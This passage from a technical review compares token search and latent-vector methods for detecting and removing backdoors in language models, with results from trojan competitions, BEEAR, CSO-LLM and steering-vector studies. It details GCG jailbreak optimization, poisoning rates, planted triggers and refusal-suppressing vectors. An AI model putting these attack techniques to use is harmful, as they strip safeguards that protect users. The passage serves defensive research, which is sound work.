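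Because the gradient only proposes swaps, it doesn't have to be exact. The GCG variant in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient and leaves the forward passes unchanged. The possible savings are limited because the forward passes account for most of GCG's computation. Changing how the search allocates its steps may help more. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues attacked ordinary chat models and found that running ten short searches and continuing the best four was faster and more reliable than running one long search.

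### What the defender has to supply

Even a defender who knows which behavior to worry about has to choose the string's length, its position in the prompt and a target text before running GCG.

A longer string has a stronger effect on the model. In Wallace and colleagues' attack on positive reviews, adding one word cut the classifier's accuracy to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%. But a longer string also gives a search for a backdoor more ways to produce the behavior without the planted trigger. A string that is too short can capture only part of the trigger, though Li and colleagues point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that a part may be enough to detect the backdoor.

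Position is probably the least important of the three choices. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on the responses of the backdoored models tested. So a search at the end of the prompt could find a trigger that the attacker had always put at the start.

The target text is harder to choose. Zou and colleagues warn against using only the first word of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", because the search could find a string like "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which would make the model begin with "Sure" but ignore the harmful request. Their target repeats the request, as in "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If the backdoor produces a category of output with no fixed wording, a set of examples can replace the single target. For the racist GPT-2 outputs, thirty hand-written statements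 worked about as well as a large collection of tweets.

These arguments apply only if the trigger is a string. In one *ToxScreen* attack, the model becomes negative whenever the conversation is about a particular celebrity, with no special word in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues think a token search could not find this trigger unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

The defender also has to turn the target into a loss. The usual choice adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens, so an improvement in any token counts equally. This can mislead the search when the model always writes its most likely next token, because a single wrong token can send the rest of the response off course. The organizers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants the exact texts that the planted triggers produced, including computer commands, so forcing every token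 mattered. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how their team, which won one of the tracks, concentrated on the least likely token. Their loss uses a smooth version of the maximum called mellowmax. With $\ell_i$ for the negative log-probability of the $i$-th of $n$ target tokens, it is

$$\text{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)=\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

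When $\omega$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $\omega$ is large, it approaches the loss of the worst token.

Suppose the target has three tokens. One candidate string gives each of them a probability of 0.6, and another gives them 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3. The average loss is 0.51 for the first string and 0.41 for the second, so an ordinary search would keep the second. But under greedy decoding, the first string is certain to produce the whole target, because no other token can have a probability above 0.4, while the second may well produce a different third token. Mellowmax with $\omega=10$ gives 0.51 for the first string and 1.09 for the second, so a search that minimizes it would keep the first.

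Straznickas and colleagues report that the mellowmax loss greatly improved GCG's performance, and that tuning GCG's other settings made it about seven times faster. Their team found strings that produced all the target texts, though no team identified the planted triggers. Mellowmax is most useful when the defender knows the exact output. If "Sure, here is" is only a stand-in for compliance, forcing its least likely token matters less.

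### Growing a trigger one token at a time

A token search can also work without gradients. Li and colleagues build the trigger from single tokens. They score every token in the vocabulary on its own and keep the best 20. They then combine each of these with every other token, in every order, keep the best 20 pairs, and do the same for triples.

Their score has to keep out ordinary positive words like "magnificent". Wallace and colleagues had dealt with such words by banning a list of them, but many tasks have no ready-made list. Li and colleagues do ban the most obvious words, and also add a penalty to the loss:

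$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z)$$

Here $z$ is the candidate trigger and $t$ is the suspected label. $M_t$ is low when adding $z$ makes the model confidently change other verdicts to $t$. $K_t$ measures how closely the model's activations for $z$ resemble those for genuine examples of $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes that resemblance. The search therefore favors tokens that change the verdict without resembling a positive review.

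They tested this on five small sentiment classifiers with the trigger "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" ranked among the five best single tokens. They list the triples for two of the models, and "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues changed the penalty to compare the shift that a candidate causes with the direction from genuine negative reviews to genuine positive ones. In their example, this moved "seriously" from 830th place to second, and "Effective" from first place to 2,354th. They then tried the search on two sets of ten backdoored copies of a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. The search recovered all 30 trigger tokens in the set where the attacker had mislabeled the poisoned examples, and 25 of 30 in the set where those examples had correct labels. Wallace and colleagues'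 method recovered none in the first set and eight in the second. This is strong evidence that a token search can find the planted phrase and not just another phrase that has the same effect.

The savings over trying every string are large. If scoring all single tokens takes time $\mathcal{T}$, then searching $K$ labels for triggers of up to $J$ tokens, with the best $N$ candidates kept each time, takes about

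$$K\Big(\mathcal{T}+N\mathcal{T}\sum_{j=2}^{J}j\Big)$$

With two labels, 20 candidates and three tokens, this comes to 202 times $\mathcal{T}$. Li and colleagues cut the vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens because they assumed an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign ones. The search then scores about 12 million strings, compared with about 195 trillion possible triples.

The search works only if some part of the trigger has an effect by itself. If "seriously" had done nothing without "Tell me", the first round would have eliminated it. Both papers also test models only as classifiers with a short list of possible answers. Li and colleagues describe free-form text as the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

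The simplest search, a look-up, applies to free-form text. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior appeared. This needs no target text because a classifier judges the finished response. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but Hughes and colleagues had added it to the list of candidates and knew its position. Adding a one-token trigger to the list gives only a small advantage, since a scan of the whole vocabulary would include it anyway. A defender looking for an unknown phrase would not have a list known to contain it.

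### The 2024 competition

The largest public trial of token search on backdoored chat models was a competition at a 2024 machine-learning security conference. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the five Llama-2 models, which the organizers had trained with poisoned human feedback. For each model, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of any question. The string couldn't contain instructions or make the model repeat one fixed answer. A reward model scored the answers to 2,300 private test questions, with lower scores for more harmful answers, and a team's result was the sum of its average scores on the five models.

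Entrants also had the reward model, so they could measure harmfulness without guessing a target text. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The table compares the three best of the 12 entries against the planted triggers.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's score | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
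|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **−37.7** | **−33.4** | **−29.7** | **−20.4** |

The winning team, TML, used random search. It started with random tokens, replaced one at random, and kept the change if the reward fell. This was far too slow with 32,001 tokens to choose from, so the team first narrowed the candidates. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so training should move their embeddings more than most. TML compared the five models' embedding tables and, for each model, kept only the tokens that stood out against all four others. This left between 33 and 62 tokens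 for four of the models. Two of the models often gave nearly the same refusal to harmful questions, so for these TML also used gradients to find tokens that made that refusal less likely.

TML's total score is 91% of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the planted triggers. Its string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, though the two share no tokens. One other team also beat the planted trigger on this model, but no entry did on the other four.

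Krystof Mitka also compared embeddings and had the competition's only exact recovery, "ILoveAppleJuice". For another model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's exclamation mark. A person can complete a half-recovered phrase like this, but not a half-recovered vector.

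The two best results depended on having several copies of the same model with different backdoors, which real defenders are unlikely to have. The organizers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although Rando and Tramèr had found 5% sufficient. Cod's method is closer to what a defender with one suspect model could do. It kept the five best strings, repeatedly cut, merged and shuffled them, and improved them with GCG, using the likelihood of harmful responses as the objective. Rando and colleagues report that the GCG steps produced the largest gains. Cod's strings made four of the five models clearly harmful, but the one for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" had almost no effect.

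## Speed and success rates measured side by side

Research teams use different models, hardware and definitions of success, so separate experiments are a poor guide to which approach is faster or more successful. A few teams have run both approaches themselves and found that latent perturbation is much faster, but how much faster depends heavily on what they counted.

### One repair loop, run with vectors and with tokens

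Zeng and colleagues built a second version of BEEAR that uses GCG to search for a string instead of tuning a vector at layer 9. They kept the rest of the loop the same, so they trained the model to refuse harmful requests with the string attached. GCG tested 256 candidates per step, and the string always went at the end of the prompt.

The comparison between versions used two of the eight models. Both models respond to the same 12-token phrase, but one learned it at the end of the prompt and the other at the start. The attack success rate (ASR) below is again the share of 120 harmful prompts containing the real trigger that GPT-4 judged to have received a fully harmful answer.

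| Planted trigger | Repair | ASR before | ASR after | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | GCG, 3 tokens | 83.33% | 55.00% | 11.4 |
| End of prompt | GCG, 12 tokens | 83.33% | 3.33% | 22.7 |
| End of prompt | BEEAR | 83.33% | 4.17% | 0.1 |
| Start of prompt | GCG, 3 tokens | 76.67% | 78.33% | 10.1 |
| Start of prompt | GCG, 12 tokens | 76.67% | 71.67% | 20.8 |
| Start of prompt | BEEAR | 76.67% | 7.50% | 0.1 |

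When the search had the right length and position, the two versions removed the backdoor about equally well, as the difference between 3.33% and 4.17% is one prompt out of 120. When the search used only three tokens, more than half of the triggered prompts still worked. On the model with its trigger at the start, BEEAR reduced harmful answers from 92 to nine. With the token search, they fell only to 86 using 12 tokens and rose to 94 using three.

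BEEAR also perturbs only the last positions of the prompt, so position alone doesn't explain why it succeeded on the second model. By layer 9, those positions contain information from the rest of the prompt, including any trigger at the start. A vector added there can imitate the trigger's effect, whereas a string at the end has to produce it through the earlier layers.

The failure of the token version is still a little surprising, because the 2026 paper on critical neurons found that moving a trigger hardly changed its effect. Zeng and colleagues planted this backdoor with only 107 harmful instructions, about half of which contained the trigger, so the model may have learned to respond to the phrase mainly at the start. The search may also have found strings that produce harmful answers without activating the backdoor, and the success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

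A defender who didn't know the trigger's position could search at both ends of the prompt, which would take roughly twice as long. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this, so their result is evidence against searching only at the end, not against token search in general. The comparison is also narrow because it covers two models with the same trigger phrase.

The time ratio is imprecise because BEEAR's time is rounded to 0.1 hours, which could mean anything from three to nine minutes. The 12-token search on the first model therefore took between 150 and 450 times as long as BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues report a 200-fold saving, which is within this range, and even a 150-fold saving would matter to a defender with many models to check.

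### Why a step of token search costs more

Most of the difference in speed comes from the work done in each step. The optimizer runs one forward pass and one backward pass to adjust a vector. GCG runs the same two passes to get its gradient and then another forward pass for each candidate string.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate these costs in arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about $2NL$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. With the cost of a forward pass as the unit, a continuous step costs 3 and a GCG step with 256 candidates costs 259:

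$$\frac{1+2+256}{1+2}\approx 86$$

For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 100-token text, each step takes about 4 trillion operations with continuous perturbation and 363 trillion with token search, a ratio of about 90. The ratio measured in the BEEAR comparison was at least 150, so token search probably also needed more steps.

Operation counts don't translate directly into running time, because a GPU can process many candidates together, using capacity that a small job would leave idle. If it can evaluate 32 candidates in the time it needs for one, the 256 evaluations in a GCG step take as long as eight forward passes. The whole step then takes 11 units of time instead of 259, less than four times as long as the continuous step. Ehghaghi and colleagues use operation counts because hardware and batching can change running times by orders of magnitude.

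Sheshadri and colleagues compared latent adversarial training (LAT), with perturbations at the embeddings as well as at four layers, with R2D2, a defense that uses GCG to produce attack strings while the model trains to refuse them. They studied jailbreaks, so the models had no planted trigger. They estimated compute by adding up all forward and backward passes, as *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) had done. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training and LAT used 9 times as many, so R2D2 needed over 700 times as many as LAT.

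R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, because its average pass took about a twentieth of the GPU time. Batching is probably the main reason, though LAT also spends a larger share of its passes on backward passes, which take longer. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and LAT on one, so R2D2 took about 4.5 times as long in elapsed time. For a defender who rents GPUs by the hour, the relevant figure is the factor of 36.

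In R2D2-style adversarial training, the search over tokens takes nearly all of the computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that updating the weights took less than 3% of the operations when training three models with 1.3 to 7.5 billion parameters.

LAT, which takes less compute than R2D2, also gave better protection overall. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one of their measures. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it trains on. GCG attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time after R2D2, compared with 1.9% after training against embedding perturbations without LAT.

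Training with continuous perturbations doesn't always help, however. *SecPO* (2026) reports an attempt to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model reads. After baseline training on a fixed set of attack texts, 1.8% of attacks succeeded. Six variants tuned ten embedding vectors during training, with different positions and numbers of steps, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. These variants required less computation than running GCG inside the training loop, but they did no better than the baseline, which required no search.

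The difference in computation between the two methods may grow with model size. In jailbreak tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each pass through the larger model takes 14 times as much computation, and the rest of the increase came from additional steps.

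### One objective in embedding space and in token space

BEEAR and its token version were both tools for repair. Li and colleagues designed *CSO-LLM* to detect backdoors in classifiers, and they tested the same objective in both spaces. As in their search of small sentiment classifiers, the objective includes a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on candidates that resemble genuine examples of the suspected label $t$. The other term measures how well a candidate trigger $z$ changes the model's verdicts to $t$:

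$$M_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(y_x\,|\,x,z)-p(t\,|\,x,z)\,\big]$$

The average runs over clean examples $x$ whose correct label $y_x$ is not $t$. $M_t$ is close to 1 when the model still assigns high probability to the correct labels and close to −1 when $z$ makes it assign high probability to $t$ on every example.

The token version builds its trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary at each stage, without using gradients. The embedding version appends a vector of zeros to the prompt's embeddings and tunes it with 200 steps of gradient descent. It then fixes that vector and tunes another one after it, repeating until a new vector improves the objective by less than 5%.

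Both versions use the same rules to decide whether a model has a backdoor. On a task with two labels, they flag the model if $-M_t$ exceeds 0.9 for either label. On a task with seven labels, they flag it if one label's value is improbably high compared with the other six. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target label.

Li and colleagues timed the methods on an A100 GPU, using a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The embedding version took about 20 minutes per model, and the token version took about 1,400 minutes (23 hours). The table lists these times alongside results for the same model and for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sorted questions into seven topics. The last column counts the tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" recovered in 20 backdoored topic classifiers.

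| Method | Minutes | Backdoored review models detected, of 80 | Backdoored topic models detected, of 40 | Clean models flagged, of 20 | Trigger tokens recovered, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, embeddings | 20 | 71 | 35 | 3 | none sought |
| CSO, tokens | 1,400 | 75 | 38 | 2 | 55 |
| Token search without the penalty | not given | 0 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 71 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| DBS | 8 | 21 | 15 | 19 | 1 |
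| CLIBE | 15 | 22 | 3 | 10 | none sought |
| UAT | 75 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8 |
| GBDA | 20 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 |

PICCOLO optimizes embeddings, and CLIBE works on the model's internal activations. DBS and GBDA tune continuous weights over the vocabulary. UAT, from Wallace and colleagues, uses gradients to guide a search over tokens.

The two CSO versions detected backdoors at similar rates, but the token version did consistently better. Over all eight combinations of model and task that Li and colleagues tested, the token version caught 448 of 480 backdoored models and the embedding version caught 412, missing about twice as many (68 against 32). The embedding version also flagged 10 of 80 clean models, compared with 5 for the token version. Li and colleagues suggest that the embedding version does slightly worse because nothing keeps its vectors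 close to those of real tokens.

The objective mattered more than whether the search used vectors or tokens. Without the penalty, the token search detected none of these backdoored models and flagged nearly all the clean ones. PICCOLO matched the embedding version of CSO on movie reviews, with no false alarms, but caught only 1 of 40 topic models. An attack designed to exploit the penalty affected both versions of CSO. When "fabulous magnificent" was the trigger for a positive verdict, neither detected any of the ten backdoored models.

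The two versions differ most in their output. The token version found most of the planted trigger in 23 hours, while Li and colleagues used the 20-minute embedding version only for detection. The extra time doesn't guarantee that a search will recover the trigger, since UAT, also a token search, found only 8 of 60 tokens.

The running times again depend on more than the number of operations. For two labels and three vectors, the embedding version takes about 1,200 gradient steps. The token version scores about 12 million strings. By the count above, that is roughly 3,000 times as much arithmetic, but it took only 70 times as long. Scoring many strings together uses a GPU efficiently, and because the strings follow the same prompts, the program may also be able to reuse much of the computation.

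The 20-minute figure also appears to exclude the time spent choosing settings. Li and colleagues make 20 copies of the suspect model, ten with an additional known backdoor and ten without, and run the embedding version on all of them for each value of $\lambda$ they consider. At 20 minutes a run, each value would take 400 minutes. If a defender tried three values, the full procedure would take about 1,220 minutes with embeddings and 2,600 with tokens, making embeddings about twice as fast. A defender who reused old settings would keep the full 70-fold advantage but would have to trust that those settings suited the new model.

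Both versions benefit in these experiments from being tested on classifiers. Each classifier answers with a single token from a short list, so one forward pass shows how well a candidate works. A chat model can give a harmful answer in many forms, so a defender may have to generate whole responses to judge a candidate.

### Timings on models that write summaries

In their October 2026 paper on backdoors that lengthen responses, Li and colleagues later applied the token search to models that write free-form text. They replaced $M_t$ with the average increase in summary length. Testing every single token, about 41,000 for Qwen3 models and 53,000 for Gemma3, took 7 to 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, depending on the model.

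The search kept the ten best candidates at each stage and covered only triggers that lengthen a response. Finding a three-token trigger took about 51 scans, compared with 202 for the two-label classifier. Those 51 scans take about 6 hours at the fastest scan speed and 17 at the slowest. Choosing the settings took more computation than the search, because it required a two-token search on each of ten altered copies, or another 210 scans. The whole procedure would take roughly 30 to 87 hours on one GPU, or 3 to 9 hours on ten.

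Across four models of 600 million to 12 billion parameters and two document collections, the search with the penalty recovered 212 of 240 tokens of "Tell me seriously", compared with 87 without it. The method with the penalty also flagged 13 of 80 clean models, so the recovery counts alone make detection look more dependable than it was.

These timings cover only the token version. The embedding version for classifiers can follow the gradient of a label's probability, but a summary's length is a count of tokens and has no gradient. A defender searching for this backdoor with embeddings would first need a smooth substitute for length, such as a low probability of the token that ends the response. The time saved would depend on how well that substitute predicts the length of the summaries the model writes.

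## Perturbations that correspond to no possible input

An internal state is reachable if some string of real tokens produces it. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum input length of $K$ accepts only

$$V+V^2+\dots+V^K$$

different strings, and each string produces one set of activations at a given layer. The number of reachable states is therefore finite. An optimizer that tunes a vector moves through a continuous region, and its loss contains no information about which points in that region a string could produce. The vector it returns may make the model misbehave in a way that no text can.

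Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the optimizer's options are also finite, but they far outnumber the possible token strings. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, has about 10^19,728 possible settings, while Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10^54 strings of twelve tokens.

As a toy example of what can go wrong, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the loss is the squared distance from (3, 3). Gradient descent on an unconstrained vector reaches (3, 3), where the loss is 0, but the lowest loss a token search can reach is 13. If the bad behavior appears only when the loss is below 5, gradient descent finds a vector that triggers it even though no token can.

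Now suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor with (−1, −1) as the trigger. The loss becomes either the squared distance from (3, 3) or 1 plus the squared distance from (−1, −1), whichever is smaller.

| Point | Is it a token? | Loss without backdoor | Loss with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | no | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 13 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 13 | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 32 | 1 |

The trigger now works, but (3, 3) still has the lowest loss. Gradient descent from (1, 1) ends at (3, 3), and the two tokens nearest to that point don't produce the behavior. Gradient descent from (0, 0) finds the trigger. The defender can't tell from a low loss whether the search has found the trigger.

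### Rounding a vector to the nearest token

A defender who wants text could replace each optimized vector with the nearest token embedding. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the resulting text can be. They tuned soft prompts that made GPT-2 models perform five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They also chose an unrelated text $p_d$ for each soft prompt $p_c$ and added a penalty for moving away from that text's embeddings:

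$$\ell'(p_c)=\ell(p_c)+\gamma\,\text{dist}(p_c,p_d)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the task and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy but rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another judged the sentiment of movie reviews but rounded to a line of code. Across 62 target texts, the rounded prompts overlapped with their targets by about 94% on average, and the relative drop in accuracy from the constraint was typically around 2% or less. Soft prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text.

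Rounding divides the space into cells, one around each token. Each cell contains infinitely many vectors that round to its token, but the layers above can respond very differently to two of them. Khashabi and colleagues argue that these differences can be greater in deeper models. In their tests, requiring the vectors to round to a chosen text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, and by 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. With only four vectors, it was hard to match the chosen text and still perform the task.

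These soft prompts started at the chosen text, and the penalty kept them near it. The experiment therefore shows that misleading soft prompts exist close to any text, but not that an ordinary search usually finds one that rounds to a fluent sentence. A defender should test the rounded string in a prompt before treating it as a trigger.

### Turning activations back into text

Later layers have no table of token vectors to which activations could be rounded, but researchers have recently learned to recover text from activations at these layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts produce different activations in standard language models, with probability one over the random initial weights. They also compared the final-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two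 identical.

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of a small GPT-2 model, in 28 seconds on average. An older method that uses gradients to find approximate prompts recovered none of them.

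If an optimized perturbation led to a reachable state, a defender could recover its text in the same way. Recovering a twelve-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take at most 384,000 trials, a tiny fraction of the number of possible strings. But the guarantee of a unique answer applies only to states that came from text, and a state that no string produces has no text to recover. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also defines the problem as starting from the activations that a real input produced.

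Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tried SIPIT on activations perturbed with steering vectors, which are added at every position to change a model's behavior. One kind of vector suppressed refusals and another gave the model an "evil" persona. In three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, SIPIT recovered the prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt because no token came close to matching the steered activations.

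When Mishra and colleagues accepted the closest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small errors. In one example, steering had made the model comply with a request to write a hacking program. The recovered prompt was the same request without the perturbation, and the model refused it. Nikolaou and colleagues' theory explains why this happens for small perturbations. SIPIT still finds the original token if the perturbation is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the original prompt usually remained the closest match even under strong steering.

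They also prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. The proof covers random vectors and the common kind of steering vector, which is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activations at one position match those of another prompt, but they would almost surely differ again at the next position.

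This theorem is less relevant to triggers than it seems, because it concerns exact equality. Even a perturbation far too small to affect the response would almost surely produce a state that no input reaches exactly. A defender needs to know whether any string produces a state close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

One of their tests with longer prompts suggests that text and steering can produce similar behavior through different internal states. They put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. So even if no text can produce the internal state that a particular vector creates, text may still produce the same behavior.

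### A working vector is weak evidence of a backdoor

Perturbations can make ordinary models misbehave, which limits how useful perturbations are for detecting backdoors. Mishra and colleagues tested six public chat models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on 572 harmful prompts. Without an attack, the models complied with 4% to 56% of the prompts, according to a simple text-matching test. When steered with a vector that suppressed refusals, they complied with at least 98%. Nobody had planted a backdoor in these models for the experiment, but a defender who treated a working vector as proof of a backdoor would have flagged all six.

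The optimized input can also supply information that the model lacks. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tuned soft prompts to extract facts, such as people's birthplaces, from the language model BERT. Their prompts extracted 48.6% of the facts in a benchmark, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier prompts made of real tokens. But prompts tuned for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, still got some facts right, because they had picked up patterns from the examples used to tune them, for instance that one answer was especially common. A simple classifier trained on the same examples guessed 24.6% of the facts correctly without using BERT.

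A defender can guard against this by running the same optimization on a control network that can't contain the behavior. For backdoors, the natural control would be a copy of the suspect model without the backdoor, which the defender usually doesn't have.

Li and colleagues also found false alarms when they tested detectors on small sentiment classifiers. CLIBE flagged all ten clean models and correctly identified only 6 of 80 backdoored ones. PICCOLO, which optimizes embeddings, flagged none of the clean models and identified 54 of the backdoored ones, so continuous optimization does not always produce false alarms.

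Restricting the search to real tokens rules out impossible inputs, but a detector must also distinguish backdoors from the model's ordinary responses. On Li and colleagues' score $-M_t$, which is at most 1, the best three-token string reached 0.999 in a backdoored model and 0.997 in a clean one, because clean classifiers also respond to strongly positive words.

### Reading a trigger from a steering vector

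A vector can contain clues to the trigger even if no text reproduces it exactly. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to interpret such vectors directly. They studied triggers that are topics or situations, such as any mention of fruit, so there was no single string to find.

Their methods extend MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", which doesn't require the defender to guess the behavior. MELBO looks for a vector $\delta$ of fixed length $c$ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

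$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=c}\ \sum_{x\in P}\Big(\sum_{t}\|h_{L,t}(x,\delta)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\|_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, $h_{L,t}$ is the activation at token position $t$, and $p$ and $q$ are settings that control how the changes add up. A large change downstream may reveal a hidden behavior. After finding one vector, MELBO can search for others at right angles to it. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier work had brought out planted backdoors this way, but in their own tests the method didn't work reliably even on their simplest backdoored model. They therefore replaced the objective with one that makes a known bad response likely.

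To make the vectors readable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognizable topics, and each has an automatically written label. Qin and colleagues built the steering vector from these features:

$$\min_v\ \mathcal{L}(Dv)+\lambda\|v\|_1$$

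The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $v$ sets how much of each to use, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when adding $Dv$ makes the bad response likely. The second term favors solutions that use few features. Ideally, a vector made from a few familiar features will resemble a state that text could produce, and the features' labels will describe the trigger.

They trained three backdoors into 8-billion-parameter Llama models, each with a fixed response.

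| Trigger | Bad response with trigger | Bad response without trigger | Features that the restricted search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% | Fruits, berries and nuts in every vector |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% | Both topics among the top three |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | 91% | 0% | Astrological signs and divine guidance, among unrelated topics |

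The astrology model was a blind test. Hua trained it and told Qin only the response, a sentence declining to use pseudoscience. After some tuning, the search returned a short list of features, including irrelevant ones about email and the word "usher". The vector only narrowed the possibilities, so Qin wrote text prompts that combined different features from the list. By observing which combinations produced the response, Qin correctly identified the trigger as astrology with language resembling divination.

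A simpler method that doesn't optimize a vector did nearly as well. It computes the gradient of the loss on ordinary prompts and ranks features by how well they align with that gradient. On the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the defender supplied only "I won't answer" as the response. On the snow-and-fruit model, the method needed two rounds. The first found snow, and the second, which used prompts about snow, found fruit.

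Qin and colleagues rightly call these successes weak evidence, because all three responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers, and fixed sentences may create unusually simple internal mechanisms. They then tried more realistic cases, including a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They supplied a warning against bananas as the response and hoped to recover the peanut allergy as the condition. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the four vectors they trained had a peanut feature among its leading features. The steered model did mention the danger to people with peanut allergies, so in this case its responses were a better clue to the condition than the vector's labels.

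They also trained vectors to make an unmodified Llama model answer "Name two moons" with "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. All the vectors produced that answer, but none had a Mars-related feature among its top ten. The gradient method listed a feature for Martian minerals at one of three layers, alongside features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. A similar test with a quotation from Descartes also failed.

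These failures have at least two possible explanations. The model may not represent the condition as a small set of features, or the loss may be lower at a vector unrelated to the condition, as the toy loss is lower at (3, 3) than at the trigger. Qin and colleagues suggest comparing the loss of the unreadable learned vector with that of a combination of features chosen by hand. If the learned vector has the lower loss, the problem is the objective, and a better optimizer wouldn't help. They stopped the project before running this comparison.

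*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes a method that steers nearly as well as MELBO with a fraction of the compute. From a single prompt about a phishing email, it found vectors that suppressed refusals for several other kinds of harmful request. An investigator could quickly collect many such vectors and still not know whether any of them resembled a trigger.

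### Removal without a reachable perturbation

A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor can argue that it matters little whether any input could produce the perturbation. The repaired model has to behave well in the states that the trigger produces, and training against an unreachable perturbation can achieve this if the resistance the model learns extends to those states.

BEEAR is stronger evidence for this argument than its success rates alone would be. Its perturbation changes activations only at the last five positions of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that the unchanged activations identify the original text, so no string with a trigger at the start could produce the perturbed state. BEEAR still made the two triggers at the start of the prompt largely ineffective, so the repair worked without the perturbation reproducing the trigger's internal state.

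Mishra and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after latent adversarial training. One forced the response to begin with "Here", and the other used a steering vector to suppress refusals.

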